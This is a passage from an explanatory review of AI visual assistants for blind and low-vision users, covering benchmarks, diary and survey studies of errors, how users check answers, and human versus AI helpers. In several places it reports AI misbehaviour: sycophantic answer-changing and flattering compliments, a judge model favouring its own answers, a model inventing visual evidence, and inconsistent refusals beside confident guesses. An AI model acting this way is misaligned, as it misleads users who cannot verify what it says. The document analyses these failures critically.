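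AI tools face the same time limit as agents, but a model does the noticing. *Audo-Sight* (Bradshaw, Riahi Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes smart glasses designed to shorten the wait. In interviews for the paper, blind and low-vision people said that a traveller asking the way to a departure gate wants a short, fast answer, whereas someone asking about the ingredients of a dish wants a complete one. The system therefore sorts questions into urgent and normal. For an urgent question, a small model running close to the user starts answering while a larger one in the cloud prepares a better reply. The software then merges the two, removing repetition and contradictions.

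Audo-Sight began answering urgent questions aloud around 80% sooner than a commercial cloud service. In a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5, 62% of BLV participants preferred Audo-Sight and another 23% thought the two performed about equally well. But if the small model gives a walker the wrong direction, they may already have turned by the time the correction arrives. Audo-Sight also responds only to questions, so users have to know there is something to ask about.

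### Do newer tools speak up without a question?

Unprompted guidance is help the assistant gives because of what it sees, without waiting for a question. Morgan's "right there" is an example. Sometimes the user has made a standing request, such as to be told when the umbrella comes into view. In other cases the assistant points out something the user hasn't mentioned and may not know is there, such as a scooter left across the pavement.

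Early reports from users of Google's Gemini are mixed. In *Our dreams have come true*, a December 2024 discussion on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, a man in Britain described asking Gemini to alert him when a bus stop came into view. Gemini confirmed the request but never alerted him, possibly because the mobile connection kept dropping. Indoors, the same kind of request worked with a cup. So at least one tool could sometimes act on a request to watch for something in the same month that ChatGPT's video feature came out.

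Others found Gemini useful but still had to lead the conversation. In May 2025, a user in another AppleVis thread, *Wo! Google Gemini live is getting close*, had it describe a room. The user got less information at first than from Be My Eyes, and kept asking questions until they had what they wanted. A presenter in Double Tap's *Live AI Vision on Android, Stellar Trek Feedback, and Smart Glasses Showdown* used Gemini to identify blinking lights and work through the menu of a desk phone, so he didn't have to call Aira. The programme concluded that AI was still a few steps away from being reliable enough for independent navigation or complex spatial tasks.

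Some tools already speak as the view changes. The iPhone's screen reader has a Live Recognition mode that describes people, doors, text and furniture indoors, according to Apple. The prototype interpreter that Aira tested can also describe the scene as the camera moves, according to Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*. But someone looking for an umbrella needs guidance, and with a running description they would have to hear about every chair and table on the way, which a helper like Morgan leaves out.

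Google's Guided Vision mode gets closer on camera aiming, because it gives spoken instructions for the reframing that Laura had to guess at. Aira spent tens of thousands of hours interpreting data to help train the mode, according to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026), and Google tested it with BLV people in countries including India, Brazil and Japan.

It is less clear whether Guided Vision describes new things that come into view without being asked. Digital Matters says users typically point the camera, ask a question and hear an answer. Keverenge mentions real-time descriptions of the surroundings, which could include unprompted ones. Neither account describes the tool mentioning something the user hadn't asked about, and Google's warning against relying on it to detect obstacles suggests that it isn't meant to announce hazards. No independent test appears to have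 been published yet. A simple one would be to repeat the spice-bottle task and see whether the tool tells the user to stop turning when the label comes into view.

### What tests of unprompted guidance measure

Researchers have started testing models on this ability directly. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 761 videos totalling about 47 hours. Blind and low-vision people filmed 530 of them and shared them on sites such as YouTube and Bilibili. Trained annotators staged the other 231, because public videos rarely show a helper guiding someone step by step towards a goal. The real footage includes covered lenses, bad lighting and upside-down pictures, so it is closer than a sighted traveller's edited video to what a tool would have to work with.

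Liu and colleagues tested current models on answering questions, guiding someone through an action and giving reminders. In the reminder task, the model has to monitor a video and announce steps, obstacles and other important things before the walker reaches them, and otherwise stay quiet. The models struggled with all three tasks, especially reminders.

Many models only respond when someone prompts them, so the researchers needed a way to find out when such a model would have spoken. They give it a fixed multiple-choice question about whether to issue an alert, and at each frame of the video they read off the probability that it assigns to "yes". A product built this way could follow a rule such as

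speak at time t if p(alert | instruction, video up to t) > threshold.

It is hard to set the threshold at which a tool announces obstacles. If the threshold is too low, announcements about every parked bicycle drown out the sounds that a blind walker relies on, but raising it too far means the tool fails to warn about a step. The best setting also varies, since a person with a cane needs to hear less about things on the ground and more about branches at head height.

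Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, reached a similar conclusion about assistants for the general public. They tested 12 models on everyday perception, predicting risks and stepping in, and found that good help takes precise timing and restraint as well as visual understanding. They then trained their own small model on examples of unprompted help. It improved on several tasks, but unevenly, so more training data of this kind doesn't seem to be a complete solution.

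Standing requests look easier to handle than general hazard warnings, because the user has already told the model what matters. *LiveCue* (November 2026) describes a way for existing models to follow live video after a single request, without retraining. The request stays in the model's context, and with each batch of new frames the model decides whether anything is worth reporting. In one example, the user asks once for the steps of a procedure and receives them as the video continues. This is very close to what the man with the spice bottle wanted, although the work isn't specifically about blind users.

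All of these tests use recorded video, in which the person walks the same way whatever the model outputs. They can check whether a warning came at the right moment, but not whether a blind person would have understood it and stopped in time.

### Whether an AI should take the initiative

Even if the technical problems were solved and an assistant could tell Laura to stop and let it see, as a volunteer would, Rudaz and colleagues doubt that it always should. A familiar worry is that an assistant that speaks unprompted can be intrusive, but they are more concerned about who decides what deserves attention. Anyone who points something out in a scene has chosen it over everything else there, and the conversation then turns to it. If an assistant helping someone look for a stain remarked that the room was untidy, it would be imposing a view about what matters in that person's home.

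They think the issue is particularly serious for blind people, who have fewer ways to check an AI's description of their surroundings and to reject it. They say an assistant could react only to the user's own behaviour, such as a hand gesture, or could keep quiet about everything except imminent threats, such as a fast-approaching car. They don't choose between these options, but suggest that copying everything a human helper does may be undesirable.

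Human helpers also steer people. Morgan decided where Laura should put her hand and when to move it, and Laura thanked her. The objection to steering is weak when the user has set the goal, because the assistant is only helping them reach it. Participants in Chang and colleagues' study wanted more initiative of this kind. One said that a tool helping him look for stairs should tell him when it detects a sign for them. Silence can also make a search harder, as it probably did for the woman who asked about the umbrella eighteen times.

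The objection is stronger for remarks that have nothing to do with the task. A volunteer might make one too, but a different volunteer answers each call, while a single AI product could tend to comment on the same things in every conversation. Letting users choose in advance what they want to hear about would help, but people can't always predict this, as with the Aira caller who asked for lots of detail and then had to stop his agent. Users would also need a quick way to silence the assistant while walking.

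An AI's voice warning of a fast-approaching car could distract someone who is listening for traffic at a crossing, just as an Aira agent's could. A developer would have to show that the warnings come early enough, and are right often enough, to be worth the interruption. A false alarm could make someone stop in the middle of the road.

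## Errors the user cannot see, and how people check them

A sighted person who doubts an app's reading of a label can look at the label, but a blind person has to find another way to check. If the answer sounds reasonable, they may not realise it needs checking. The damage depends on how often the tools are wrong and how many of the mistakes people catch.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues provide the most detailed record of AI mistakes in daily life, from a two-week diary study of 20 people that ran between October and December 2024. Their app, VisionPal, used GPT-4o to describe each photo in one sentence before participants asked any questions. The researchers compared the descriptions and answers in 551 diary entries with the photos.

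### Accurate descriptions, less accurate answers

A description scored 3 if it had no hallucinations, 2 if it had one and 1 if it had more. The average score was 2.9, and about 92% of descriptions scored 3.

Answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Participants asked 549 questions that the photo contained enough information to answer, with these results:

| VisionPal's response | Questions | Share |
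|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstained | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question, or a technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

Of all responses, 122 (22.2%) contained something false. Among the 468 questions that got an answer, the rate was 26%. The researchers had excluded 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photo, so those don't explain the errors.

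Participants nevertheless gave the app an average of 3.76 out of 5 for trust. They rated it 1 or 2 in only 26 of the 446 completed surveys, typically because they had discovered a mistake straight away. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould on it. The app said no, but a friend could see the mould. Someone alone would have had no reason to give the app a lower rating, so the trust ratings partly reflect how many errors people discovered.

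A score of 3.76 is more reasonable than it may look, though, because people rated each entry as a whole, including the description, which was usually right. The researchers had also told them not to make critical decisions based only on the app, so someone might trust an answer but not enough to take a pill because of it. But people can become less cautious. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking after a run of accurate answers.

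### Why follow-up questions fail more often

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The description "A bottle of medicine on a counter" gets full marks because it contains no hallucination, even if the user wanted to know the dose. When the user asks for the dose, the model has to give a number, and a wrong number counts as false.

Answering questions is also harder than describing a photo, because a description can be limited to what is large and clear, while people tend to ask about what it left out, such as small print on the side of a bottle. Of the answers to the 156 questions about text, 34.6% contained something false. Answers about visual features such as colour were much more accurate, with 77% correct.

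Numbers caused particular trouble, including cooking times, oven temperatures and medicine doses. A misread digit is harder to notice than a misread word because it produces another believable number, while a misread word often makes the sentence odd.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training makes this worse. Developers tune chat models on people's ratings of their answers, and people dislike hearing "I am unsure", so the tuning may reward plausible guesses over abstentions. The diary study didn't test this explanation, but the pattern of abstentions fits it. Most of VisionPal's refusals to read text came when it classed the content as sensitive, and it wasn't very consistent. It read out one man's letter about his salary in full but refused to extract similar details for someone else. When text was unreadable, it still gave a confident-sounding answer. VisionPal abstained on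 10.8% of questions, but this did little to protect users from wrong answers.

### What newer models do with blind people's photos

The diary study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Garg and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, on 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind people. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of products in clean photos, but only 75% in photos that were blurred, rotated, badly framed or otherwise flawed, and 69% in photos with several flaws.

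Garg and colleagues included a photo only if at least three of five sighted crowd workers had been able to describe it, so the 75% measures how far the model fell short on flawed photos that most sighted people could still make sense of.

Open models, which anyone can download, did worse on a broader set of questions. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that blind people had asked about their own photos. Accuracy ranged from 40% to 76%, and the two best models had been trained on material from the same collection. When the researchers translated questions into 34 other languages, no model scored above 45%. They also asked about things that a video didn't show clearly enough to answer. When asked what was written on a parcel, one model replied "Amazon".

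In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026), Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, says that the models give their most confident answers to the hardest questions. The models tested were fairly small, so their scores probably understate what commercial tools could do even in 2025.

No one appears to have published a test of the leading 2026 models on still photos taken by blind people. *PAVE* (November 2026) compares twelve models on first-person video from blind people, but at least one of them, InternVL2.5, is from a series that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested in 2025.

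Two October 2026 studies of other kinds of pictures give some indirect evidence. In *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), sighted people and 14 models named objects in photos blurred to varying degrees. Blur made every model less accurate. The three leading commercial models lost as much accuracy as the people did, and no model tolerated more blur than people. The people saw each photo for only a fifth of a second, whereas a volunteer on a call can keep looking and ask for a better view.

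*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 522 difficult visual reasoning tasks, and the model got 53.6% right. The researchers then asked the same questions without the pictures and videos. One question was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The model answered that the director was too far away, although it had no picture to judge the distance from. The tasks are much harder than reading a soup can, so the 53.6% score is a poor guide to everyday accuracy. But the example shows that a leading model in late 2026 can still make up visual evidence.

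So even if current tools make fewer mistakes overall, it isn't clear how well they handle a blurred pill bottle, which matters more here.

### Errors that hurt people

In AFB's 2025 survey, 61 of the 290 blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions (21%) said the AI had made a mistake that hurt them. The figure was 9% among sighted users, whether or not they had another disability. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest the rate is higher for blind and low-vision users because they can't check the picture by looking and more often use the tools for high-stakes tasks, such as reading medical or financial papers. Blind and low-vision users also use the tools far more often, which alone would expose them to more mistakes.

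The 21% covers a wide range of harm. According to Silverman and colleagues, who published the first results of the survey in March 2026, the question was whether a mistake had hurt people or made their life harder. That could include wasting fifteen minutes, so the figure could overstate how many people came to serious harm. It could also miss some people who were harmed without knowing why, because people can only report mistakes they know about.

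One participant asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of topical medication, and it answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". They noticed the error because the medication was not a tablet, but the same answer would have sounded normal for a bottle of tablets. They now confirm this kind of information with a human. Another participant used AI to help with tax forms that a screen reader couldn't read. The information it gave them would have led to serious filing mistakes if they hadn't checked with a person.

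These figures are from August 2026 and differ slightly from those in the March report. In March, 91 disabled and 15 nondisabled people reported harm from AI descriptions. In August, the counts were 75 and 15. The August analysis excluded people whose later answers showed they didn't use AI descriptions, which probably explains most of the drop. The share of all users who called the descriptions "mostly accurate" rose from 53.5% to 57%.

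#### Do deaf people notice more errors?

The survey asked similar questions about AI captions, which turn speech into text. Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to call AI descriptions mostly accurate (59% versus 52%), but less likely to call captions mostly accurate (50% versus 59%). Silverman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that disabled people are better at detecting errors in captions than in descriptions.

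This is plausible for deaf people. A misheard sentence often reads like nonsense, and someone who lip-reads or has some hearing can compare the caption with the speaker. But only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users in the August analysis were deaf or hard of hearing. The others could hear the speech, so their low ratings are very weak evidence of how well deaf people catch mistakes. Of the 54, 13 (24%) said a caption error had hurt them, close to the 21% of BLV users who said the same of description errors, so deaf users evidently miss many caption errors too.

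### How people check an answer

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews from autumn 2023 with 26 people, all but one totally blind, about how they check the output of AI tools. All 26 used Seeing AI and only seven used Be My AI, so many of the mistakes they described came from older software. The same checks also work with newer tools.

People can catch some errors by using what they already know. One person tried Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Many interviewees practised in familiar places like this, where mistakes did no harm, to learn what a tool was good at. They also got used to certain text-recognition errors, such as "dot corn" for "dot com", and corrected them without thinking. This only works when the wrong answer seems implausible. Seeing AI read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of 1 October,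 when the date was 10 January. The user didn't know what was printed, so they had little reason to doubt it.

People can catch some errors by touch or sound. One interviewee could tell canned beans from canned corn by shaking the cans. Another was told that a package might be an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but could feel three corn cobs under cellophane. A third knew from the fabric that a shirt Seeing AI had called light blue was the lavender one.

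These checks fail for things that feel alike. In Garg and colleagues' survey, one participant said a tool had identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband is very allergic. The mistake was in the safe direction, but the cans would have felt the same if the tool had mistaken peaches for pears. Garg and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with cans, bags of chips and other common foods, in which blind and low-vision participants caught only half of a recognition tool's errors, even after several attempts.

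**Other devices and sources.** People scanned letters with a second device, or searched online for a brand they had never heard of. Be My AI told one person the extension number of their office phone, and when they dialled it to see if the phone would ring, they reached the school counsellor instead. Dialling was a particularly good check because it didn't rely on reading the phone again. In Garg and colleagues' survey, someone noticed that a prescription was taking too long to finish and called the pharmacy.

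Alharbi and colleagues found that people turned to a sighted friend or relative they trusted when the information was important and something seemed off, and asked whoever was around when little was at stake. Be My AI told one teacher that there was a vending machine in the staff room. This seemed unlikely, so the teacher waited for a colleague to finish a conversation and asked, and the colleague confirmed it. Another interviewee sometimes asked the driver who picked them up what colour their shirt was, to see if the app had got it right.

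Sighted people also helped blind and low-vision users use the tools better. One man's father showed him where to point the camera on a utility bill so that it captured the amount due and not his account number. The amount is always in the same place, so he could use that advice every month.

More than half of the people in Garg and colleagues' survey said they "rarely" or never verified product information with a sighted person. Many AI answers are unimportant or easy to check by touch, so skipping this step isn't necessarily careless. Some of Alharbi's interviewees avoided using AI for things they couldn't check, such as looking for stains on clothes.

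### Arguing with the tool

When a sighted person describes something, the listener can question the description. One of Alharbi's interviewees gave the example of being told that something is blue and asking whether it is dark or light blue. Seeing AI, as the interviewees knew it in 2023, gave a description but did not let users ask about it. Be My AI let users reply, so some tried to correct it.

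Users who challenged the AI's errors got mixed results. The teacher with the wrong extension number told Be My AI about the mistake and got an apology. In another user's photo of himself on a nature trail, Be My AI mistook his white cane for a hiking pole, and it repeated the error when he asked which of the two it was. In the diary study, a man trying to change a printer cartridge challenged VisionPal's false claim that the printer had built-in braille markings.

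An AI's apology is weak evidence that its first answer was wrong. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that multimodal models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so a model may also change a correct answer when someone questions it. A user who doesn't already know the truth can't tell whether the model changed its answer because it was wrong. Asking it to read out the exact words on a label, or taking another photo, gives the user more evidence. Some users corrected the AI in the hope that it would learn, but Alharbi and colleagues point out that this doesn't always happen.

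Several interviewees wanted the tool to show a confidence rating. One woman, whose app had described her cat as a rattlesnake, thought "10% rattlesnake" would at least have been more informative. Another interviewee said an accuracy rating would tell him when to stop and find a person to read the document. But one doubted that the software could calculate such a figure without the original to compare against, and another just wanted to know whether the tool was working. Both sceptics have a point, because a 90% rating on a dose that the tool gets wrong half the time is worse than no rating.

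Users often can't tell whether an error came from the model or the photo. Two-thirds of those who answered in Garg and colleagues' survey said taking a good photo was the hardest part of using these tools. Only six of the 86 participants felt very or extremely confident that they knew what was wrong when a tool rejected a photo. One participant complained that it isn't enough to be told the photo is bad, because many users have been blind from birth and don't know how to fix it.

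### Why a second AI tool may repeat the mistake

Asking another app is quick and doesn't bother anyone. If two apps each get 20% of answers wrong, it is tempting to calculate that both will be wrong only 4% of the time. This assumes that their errors are independent. In general,

chance that both are wrong = chance that the first is wrong × chance that the second is wrong when the first is.

If the first app is wrong 20% of the time, and the second is wrong in 70% of those cases, both will be wrong 14% of the time. The 70% is hypothetical, but there are good reasons to expect the apps' errors to overlap.

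Two apps may use the same model. Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT, which Garg and colleagues list as the most common AI tools in their survey, all ran on GPT-4-class models from OpenAI. A user who switched between them was mostly asking the same model again, but may have thought they were getting a second opinion.

Different models can also fail on the same photo. Garg and colleagues tested four models from different developers, and none could fully identify a rotated can of Campbell's corn chowder or a blurred box of Pillsbury cake mix. If glare hides the dose on a label, any dose a model gives is a guess, and because the models were all trained on similar text, they may well give the same common dose.

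When two tools disagree, the user learns that at least one of them is wrong. When one of Alharbi's interviewees photographed a room, TapTapSee and Seeing AI disagreed about whether it contained a clock or a hat. The interviewee knew not to rely on either answer, but still couldn't tell what was there.

Using AI to check AI answers systematically also has problems. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges of answers to questions about video, of the kind a blind person might ask. One of the seven, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had planted errors in correct answers. Given a correct answer and the version with a planted error, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the correct one in 65% of pairs, whichever order they came in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50%, although it had planted the errors. When GPT-5.4 compared its own answer with the reference answer, it chose its own 94%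 of the time.

Some of GPT-5.4's answers may have been better than the reference, so the 94% may not all be bias. But when a user asks a model whether its last answer was right, a yes is probably weak evidence that it was.

A second tool is more useful if it gets different information from the first, such as a new photo from another angle, a barcode, or a prescription label with a radio chip that a device reads aloud. One of Garg's participants mentioned these labels as a safer option for medicines.

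### How often do human helpers get it wrong?

People treat a sighted person's answer as definitive, and researchers mostly do too. None of the studies of AI errors above measured how often a volunteer, a paid interpreter or a relative makes a mistake on the same requests, so it is unclear whether the 22.2% figure is worse than the human error rate.

Humans make mistakes too. Garg and colleagues planned to use crowd workers' captions as the correct answers in their test, but not all of the captions identified the product correctly, so they labelled the photos themselves and had a second researcher confirm each label. They also cite an analysis of 265 photos of medicine packages taken by blind people, which found that only 46% of the photos were legible. A sighted helper with only one of the illegible photos couldn't have read the package either.

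A volunteer on a live call can ask the user to turn the bottle, which should prevent many of these failures. But if a volunteer confidently misread a dose, both people would think the call had succeeded, so Be My Eyes' claim that over 90% of calls succeed doesn't show how often volunteers avoid such errors.

At least one older study measured errors in guided walking, though it doesn't help with labels. In that 2008 study by Bujacz and colleagues, cited by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, guides who were physically present were faster and made fewer errors than remote ones.

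The missing study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give blind participants packages with known contents, have them ask a volunteer and an AI tool about each one, and count the false answers. They should also count how often the answer was "I can't tell," since volunteers and AI tools may differ more on that than on false answers.

### When a human check is worth the trouble

Even without good data on human error, it's possible to work out what the decision depends on. Let p be the chance of ending up with an unnoticed error when using AI alone, and q the chance when a person checks the answer as well. L is the loss if an error goes unnoticed and c is the cost of asking. Using AI alone has an expected loss of p × L. With a human check, the total is q × L + c. Asking pays when

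(p − q) × L > c,

or in other words when L is greater than c / (p − q).

Here L is the number of minutes someone would give up to avoid the mistake. If calling a volunteer takes five minutes, AI alone leaves an unnoticed error 20% of the time (p), and a human check reduces this to 2% (q), then calling is worthwhile when L is more than 5 / (0.20 − 0.02), or about 28 minutes. With a much better AI tool, p might be 2% and q 1%, which would raise the threshold to 500 minutes, or more than eight hours.

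| p | q | c | A check pays if the mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 5 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 0.13 | 0.02 | 5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 5 minutes | 500 minutes |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 30 seconds | 50 minutes |

All of these numbers are illustrative, but the 0.13 has some basis in evidence. In the diary study, 26% of answers contained something false, and participants in the food experiment caught about half of the errors they met. Multiplying 0.26 by the half they missed gives 0.13. The two studies used different tools and tasks, so this is a rough guess for GPT-4o in 2024, and it would be too high for most tools now.

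Between the first and third rows, the AI's unnoticed errors fall tenfold, but the threshold rises 18-fold because the human has so little left to catch. Better AI could therefore soon make most checks on small things pointless. Suppose someone wants garlic powder and may be holding turmeric, a mix-up that one of Garg's participants reported. If the wrong spice would ruin a dinner that took 40 minutes to cook, a call is worth it in the first row but not in the third. A wrong dose that puts someone in hospital for two days takes up nearly 3,000 minutes, even before counting the danger, so a check is still worth it in every row.

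The last row describes the teacher in the staff room. When someone is already there and a question takes 30 seconds, it makes sense to check much less important things. This matches Alharbi and colleagues' finding that people went out of their way for a human check only when the stakes were high.

Quick checks should come first. Shaking a can takes two seconds, and if that settles the question, there's no reason to call anyone. If the helper is no more accurate than the AI (q is as high as p), asking is never worthwhile, however serious the mistake would be. This could happen when a volunteer has to read out a long serial number over a bad connection.

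In practice, users can't easily know p, the chance that a particular answer is wrong, and an average over all questions doesn't help much. They can still make a reasonable guess, since they have more reason to doubt a number than a colour, and text read from a curved bottle than from a flat page. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues want tools to show how uncertain each answer is, which would help if the figures matched the real error rates.

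The rule also treats a tiny chance of a disaster the same as a large chance of a nuisance if probability times harm is equal. Someone with a severe allergy may reasonably want more protection and call a person anyway. On the other hand, five minutes is often too low an estimate of c, since asking a person can also mean giving up privacy or feeling embarrassed, which for some people matters far more than the time.

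## Taste, social meaning and human contact

Two sighted people could disagree about whether a turquoise top is too summery for autumn. The question has no single right answer, unlike a question about a dose, which a volunteer can settle by reading the label. Someone who asks about the top mostly wants to know how it will come across to the people they are about to meet.

Questions about appearance often mix fact and judgement. Anyone with decent eyesight can spot a stain on a shirt, but whether the shirt goes with the trousers depends on convention. Whether the outfit suits a funeral also depends on the family holding it, and a helper has to know something about the wearer and the other guests to answer well.

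In *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how people use Be My AI for questions like these. They interviewed 14 US users, ten blind and four with low vision, and examined 50 of the tool's descriptions, taken from four of the interviewees and from social media. They finished the interviews before March 2024, within about six months of Be My AI's official release, so newer versions may have fixed some of the problems they found.

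### Moods, ages and outfits

Be My AI usually ended a description with an interpretation, such as describing a person as "friendly and approachable" or saying that a dog appeared to be happy. One woman disliked hearing that a cat looked peaceful and rested, and said she might only want the facts. Another liked getting the tool's description of her dogs' moods but wanted to be able to change it. She lives with the dogs, so she knows a lot about their moods that the photo doesn't show.

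Faces raise the same problem. A photo can show that a man is "smiling slightly", but calling him "friendly and approachable" is a guess about how he would react if someone walked up to him. Anyone who has only the photo, including a volunteer, has to make that guess. A friend who was in the room can judge better because they may have heard the joke that made him smile.

Three participants said Be My AI had trouble with gender. It described a woman as having short hair because her ponytail was out of sight, and it called a woman who did have short hair just "a person". It also called someone "an old woman" because her hair was grey, and the participant would have preferred "a woman with grey hair". One complaint, that the tool overestimated a girl's age by one year, seems harsh.

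Xie and colleagues think sighted assistants would do better here because they can use context and cultural knowledge, and they suggest that the AI pass such questions to a person. They didn't show the same photos to sighted people to test this. A volunteer can't see a hidden ponytail either, so it's probably mainly people who know the woman in the picture who would do better.

Leaving such details out also annoys users. In *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), an interview study with 21 blind and low-vision people, one participant complained that AI descriptions are sometimes too cautious to be useful. When she is posting a photo, she can't tell from "two people" which is Jennifer and which is Rita, and the tool may omit skin tone or gender. One of Xie's participants enjoyed hearing that a friend in a picture was East Asian, because a blind person doesn't always find that out.

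Participants were split on using Be My AI for clothes. Three used it to identify colours and patterns but preferred to choose outfits themselves or ask a sighted person. One of them said she would never use it for anything that needed "human subjectivity", and described some AI output as "complete nonsense". Another used it to check her makeup but was more confident asking a sighted person.

Others were happy to take Be My AI's advice. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same 14 interviews, describes a woman who asked it whether she could wear her turquoise top in the fall. It suggested toning the top down with a cardigan or chunky boots, so she picked greyish ankle boots and sent a photo, and it approved. The advice was conventional, but she was asking about a convention, and a model trained on huge amounts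 of ordinary writing should have learned those fairly well.

### Knowing what the question is for

A human helper can often work out why someone is asking. One of Xie's participants wanted to adjust her thermostat, and Be My AI could recognise the thermostat on the wall but not tell her the temperature or how to change it. She called a volunteer, who told her it looked like 69, asked what temperature she wanted, and had her keep turning until it reached 71. Another time she was searching for something with the lights off, and the helper told her to turn them on. She thought an AI would just have said the room was dark.

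Sometimes an AI tool can detect what matters but doesn't mention it until the user explains what she needs to know. In an example from social media, a user photographed three eggs in a frying pan without telling Be My AI why. It described the yolks and whites in detail. When she asked whether there was any shell, it found a small piece near the broken yolk and described where it was.

The answer to a question of taste can depend on the occasion. Makeup that is fine for the supermarket may not be fine for a wedding. One participant in *More than One Step at a Time* (2025), a study of how women with vision impairments do their makeup, does her own for the supermarket but asks for help before a wedding.

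Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recommend that AI assistants find out the user's goal, restate it, and then mention only the relevant facts. Their participants also wanted different amounts of detail, with one preferring depth and another efficiency. A participant in Chang and colleagues' study gave ChatGPT a purpose by saying that they were trying to describe a cup to a blind person who had never had sight.

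When stating the purpose is enough to get a useful answer from an AI tool, the advantage of human help is fairly small, since it saves the user only a sentence or two. That advantage should also shrink as tools get better at asking and remembering. But people can't always say what they need to know. A woman interviewed for *Before, I Asked My Mom* recalled that Aira once "saved" her when her bra was showing. It's hard to ask about a problem like that without already suspecting it, and asking "how do I look?" only helps if the helper is willing to mention it.

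### Whose opinion is worth having

*More than One Step at a Time* shows most clearly how people choose between human and AI opinions. Researchers watched 15 women do their makeup over video, asked them about each step, and showed the recordings to five professional makeup artists. All 15 women asked other people to check their makeup, and eight also used general-purpose AI apps. The women trusted human feedback most, but often nobody was there to give it.

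They especially valued help from people who knew them. One woman goes back to the same assistant at a Chanel counter, who already knows which colours she likes and that she doesn't want to discuss anti-ageing products. Another also asks AI, but always sends the photo to a friend first.

The AI tools did badly on both fact and judgement. Estée Lauder's makeup app told one woman that she looked great. She then tried Be My AI, which found a spot on her forehead, but neither tool noticed a mistake in her eye makeup. Participants also complained about generic compliments. One wanted to know whether her contour looked muddy and where to blend it, which she couldn't learn from "looks good." Another said, "I'm not gonna dissolve," and wanted to be told if she was doing her makeup wrong.

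Of course, people give empty compliments too. Praise is only informative if the person would have said something else had the makeup looked bad:

odds it looks good after praise = odds before × (chance of praise if it looks good ÷ chance of praise if it looks bad).

Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that her makeup looks fine. A polite colleague says "lovely" 95% of the time when it looks fine and 90% of the time when it doesn't, so hearing it from him raises her estimate only to 81%. Her sister also says "lovely" 95% of the time when it looks fine, but only 20% of the time when it doesn't, so hearing it from her raises the estimate to 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it helps to know the person giving the opinion. The woman has learned over many years how blunt her sister is, but she has no such experience with a volunteer.

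She could quickly test an AI tool by smudging her lipstick on purpose and asking how she looks, to see whether it mentions the smudge. She can repeat this as often as she likes without embarrassing anyone, but the result may stop being valid when the company changes the model. Companies also have some commercial incentive to make their tools flatter users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally, even though it can distort their judgement. The study wasn't about blind people or makeup, and the women with vision impairments said they wanted honesty, but people may still return more often to a tool that is nice to them.

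#### When sighted people disagree

Some of Xie's participants thought Be My AI was better than volunteers for help with clothes because it was more consistent. One man said each volunteer has "a different way of seeing things". Another man was helped by a volunteer who hadn't mentioned being colour-blind and told him the wrong colour for a tie.

Colour is mostly a matter of fact, so a more consistent tool is useful if it is also accurate. The 2024 paper describes Be My AI as exceptionally precise about colours, patterns and makeup, with no discrepancies reported. But this is weak evidence of accuracy, because ten of the 14 users were blind and would have missed many errors.

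Disagreement among volunteers is more useful when the question is about taste. If two out of three volunteers think a tie clashes with a shirt, some guests at a wedding probably will too. Asking one AI tool three times mostly produces answers that reflect the same taste.

Other participants wanted detail more than an opinion. One said human helpers can get overwhelmed by a busy scene and struggle to decide what to describe. Another said a relative might not think to mention a picture frame on the wall, whereas Be My AI "just described everything", so she could imagine how the house was decorated. For people forming their own taste, a long neutral description from a tool that doesn't get tired may be better than a friend's verdict. Mirchandani reported this thoroughness as a fault when users want one specific detail.

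So human helpers don't seem to have generally better judgement than AI tools. The best human answers come from someone who knows the user and will be honest with them, and a randomly chosen volunteer may not meet either condition.

### AI as a mirror

Until recently, a blind person who wanted to know how their face looked had to ask someone. Milagros Costabel, a blind freelance journalist, wrote an article for the BBC about using AI instead. The Batch, a newsletter about AI, summarised it in *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind*.

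Costabel photographs her face with Be My Eyes when she applies skin-care products. The AI criticises her appearance as well as describing it. It told her that her skin fell short of an "almost perfect example of reflective skin". It also suggested that her face might look more like what is "objectively considered beautiful in your culture" if her jaw were less elongated.

The comment about her jaw is bad advice even by its own standard, since one culture's idea of beauty isn't objective and skin cream won't change the shape of a jaw. The model presumably learned this ideal from published text and pictures, which include plenty of advertising. A sighted woman who got the same comment could look in a mirror and decide her jaw was fine, but Costabel would have to ask someone else or live with the comment.

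She also interviewed a blind man of 20 who used AI to pick photos for a dating profile. Its descriptions of his hair colour and expressions didn't match his own idea of them, and he said this can make a person feel insecure. Many of the people she talked to found the experience empowering and disorienting.

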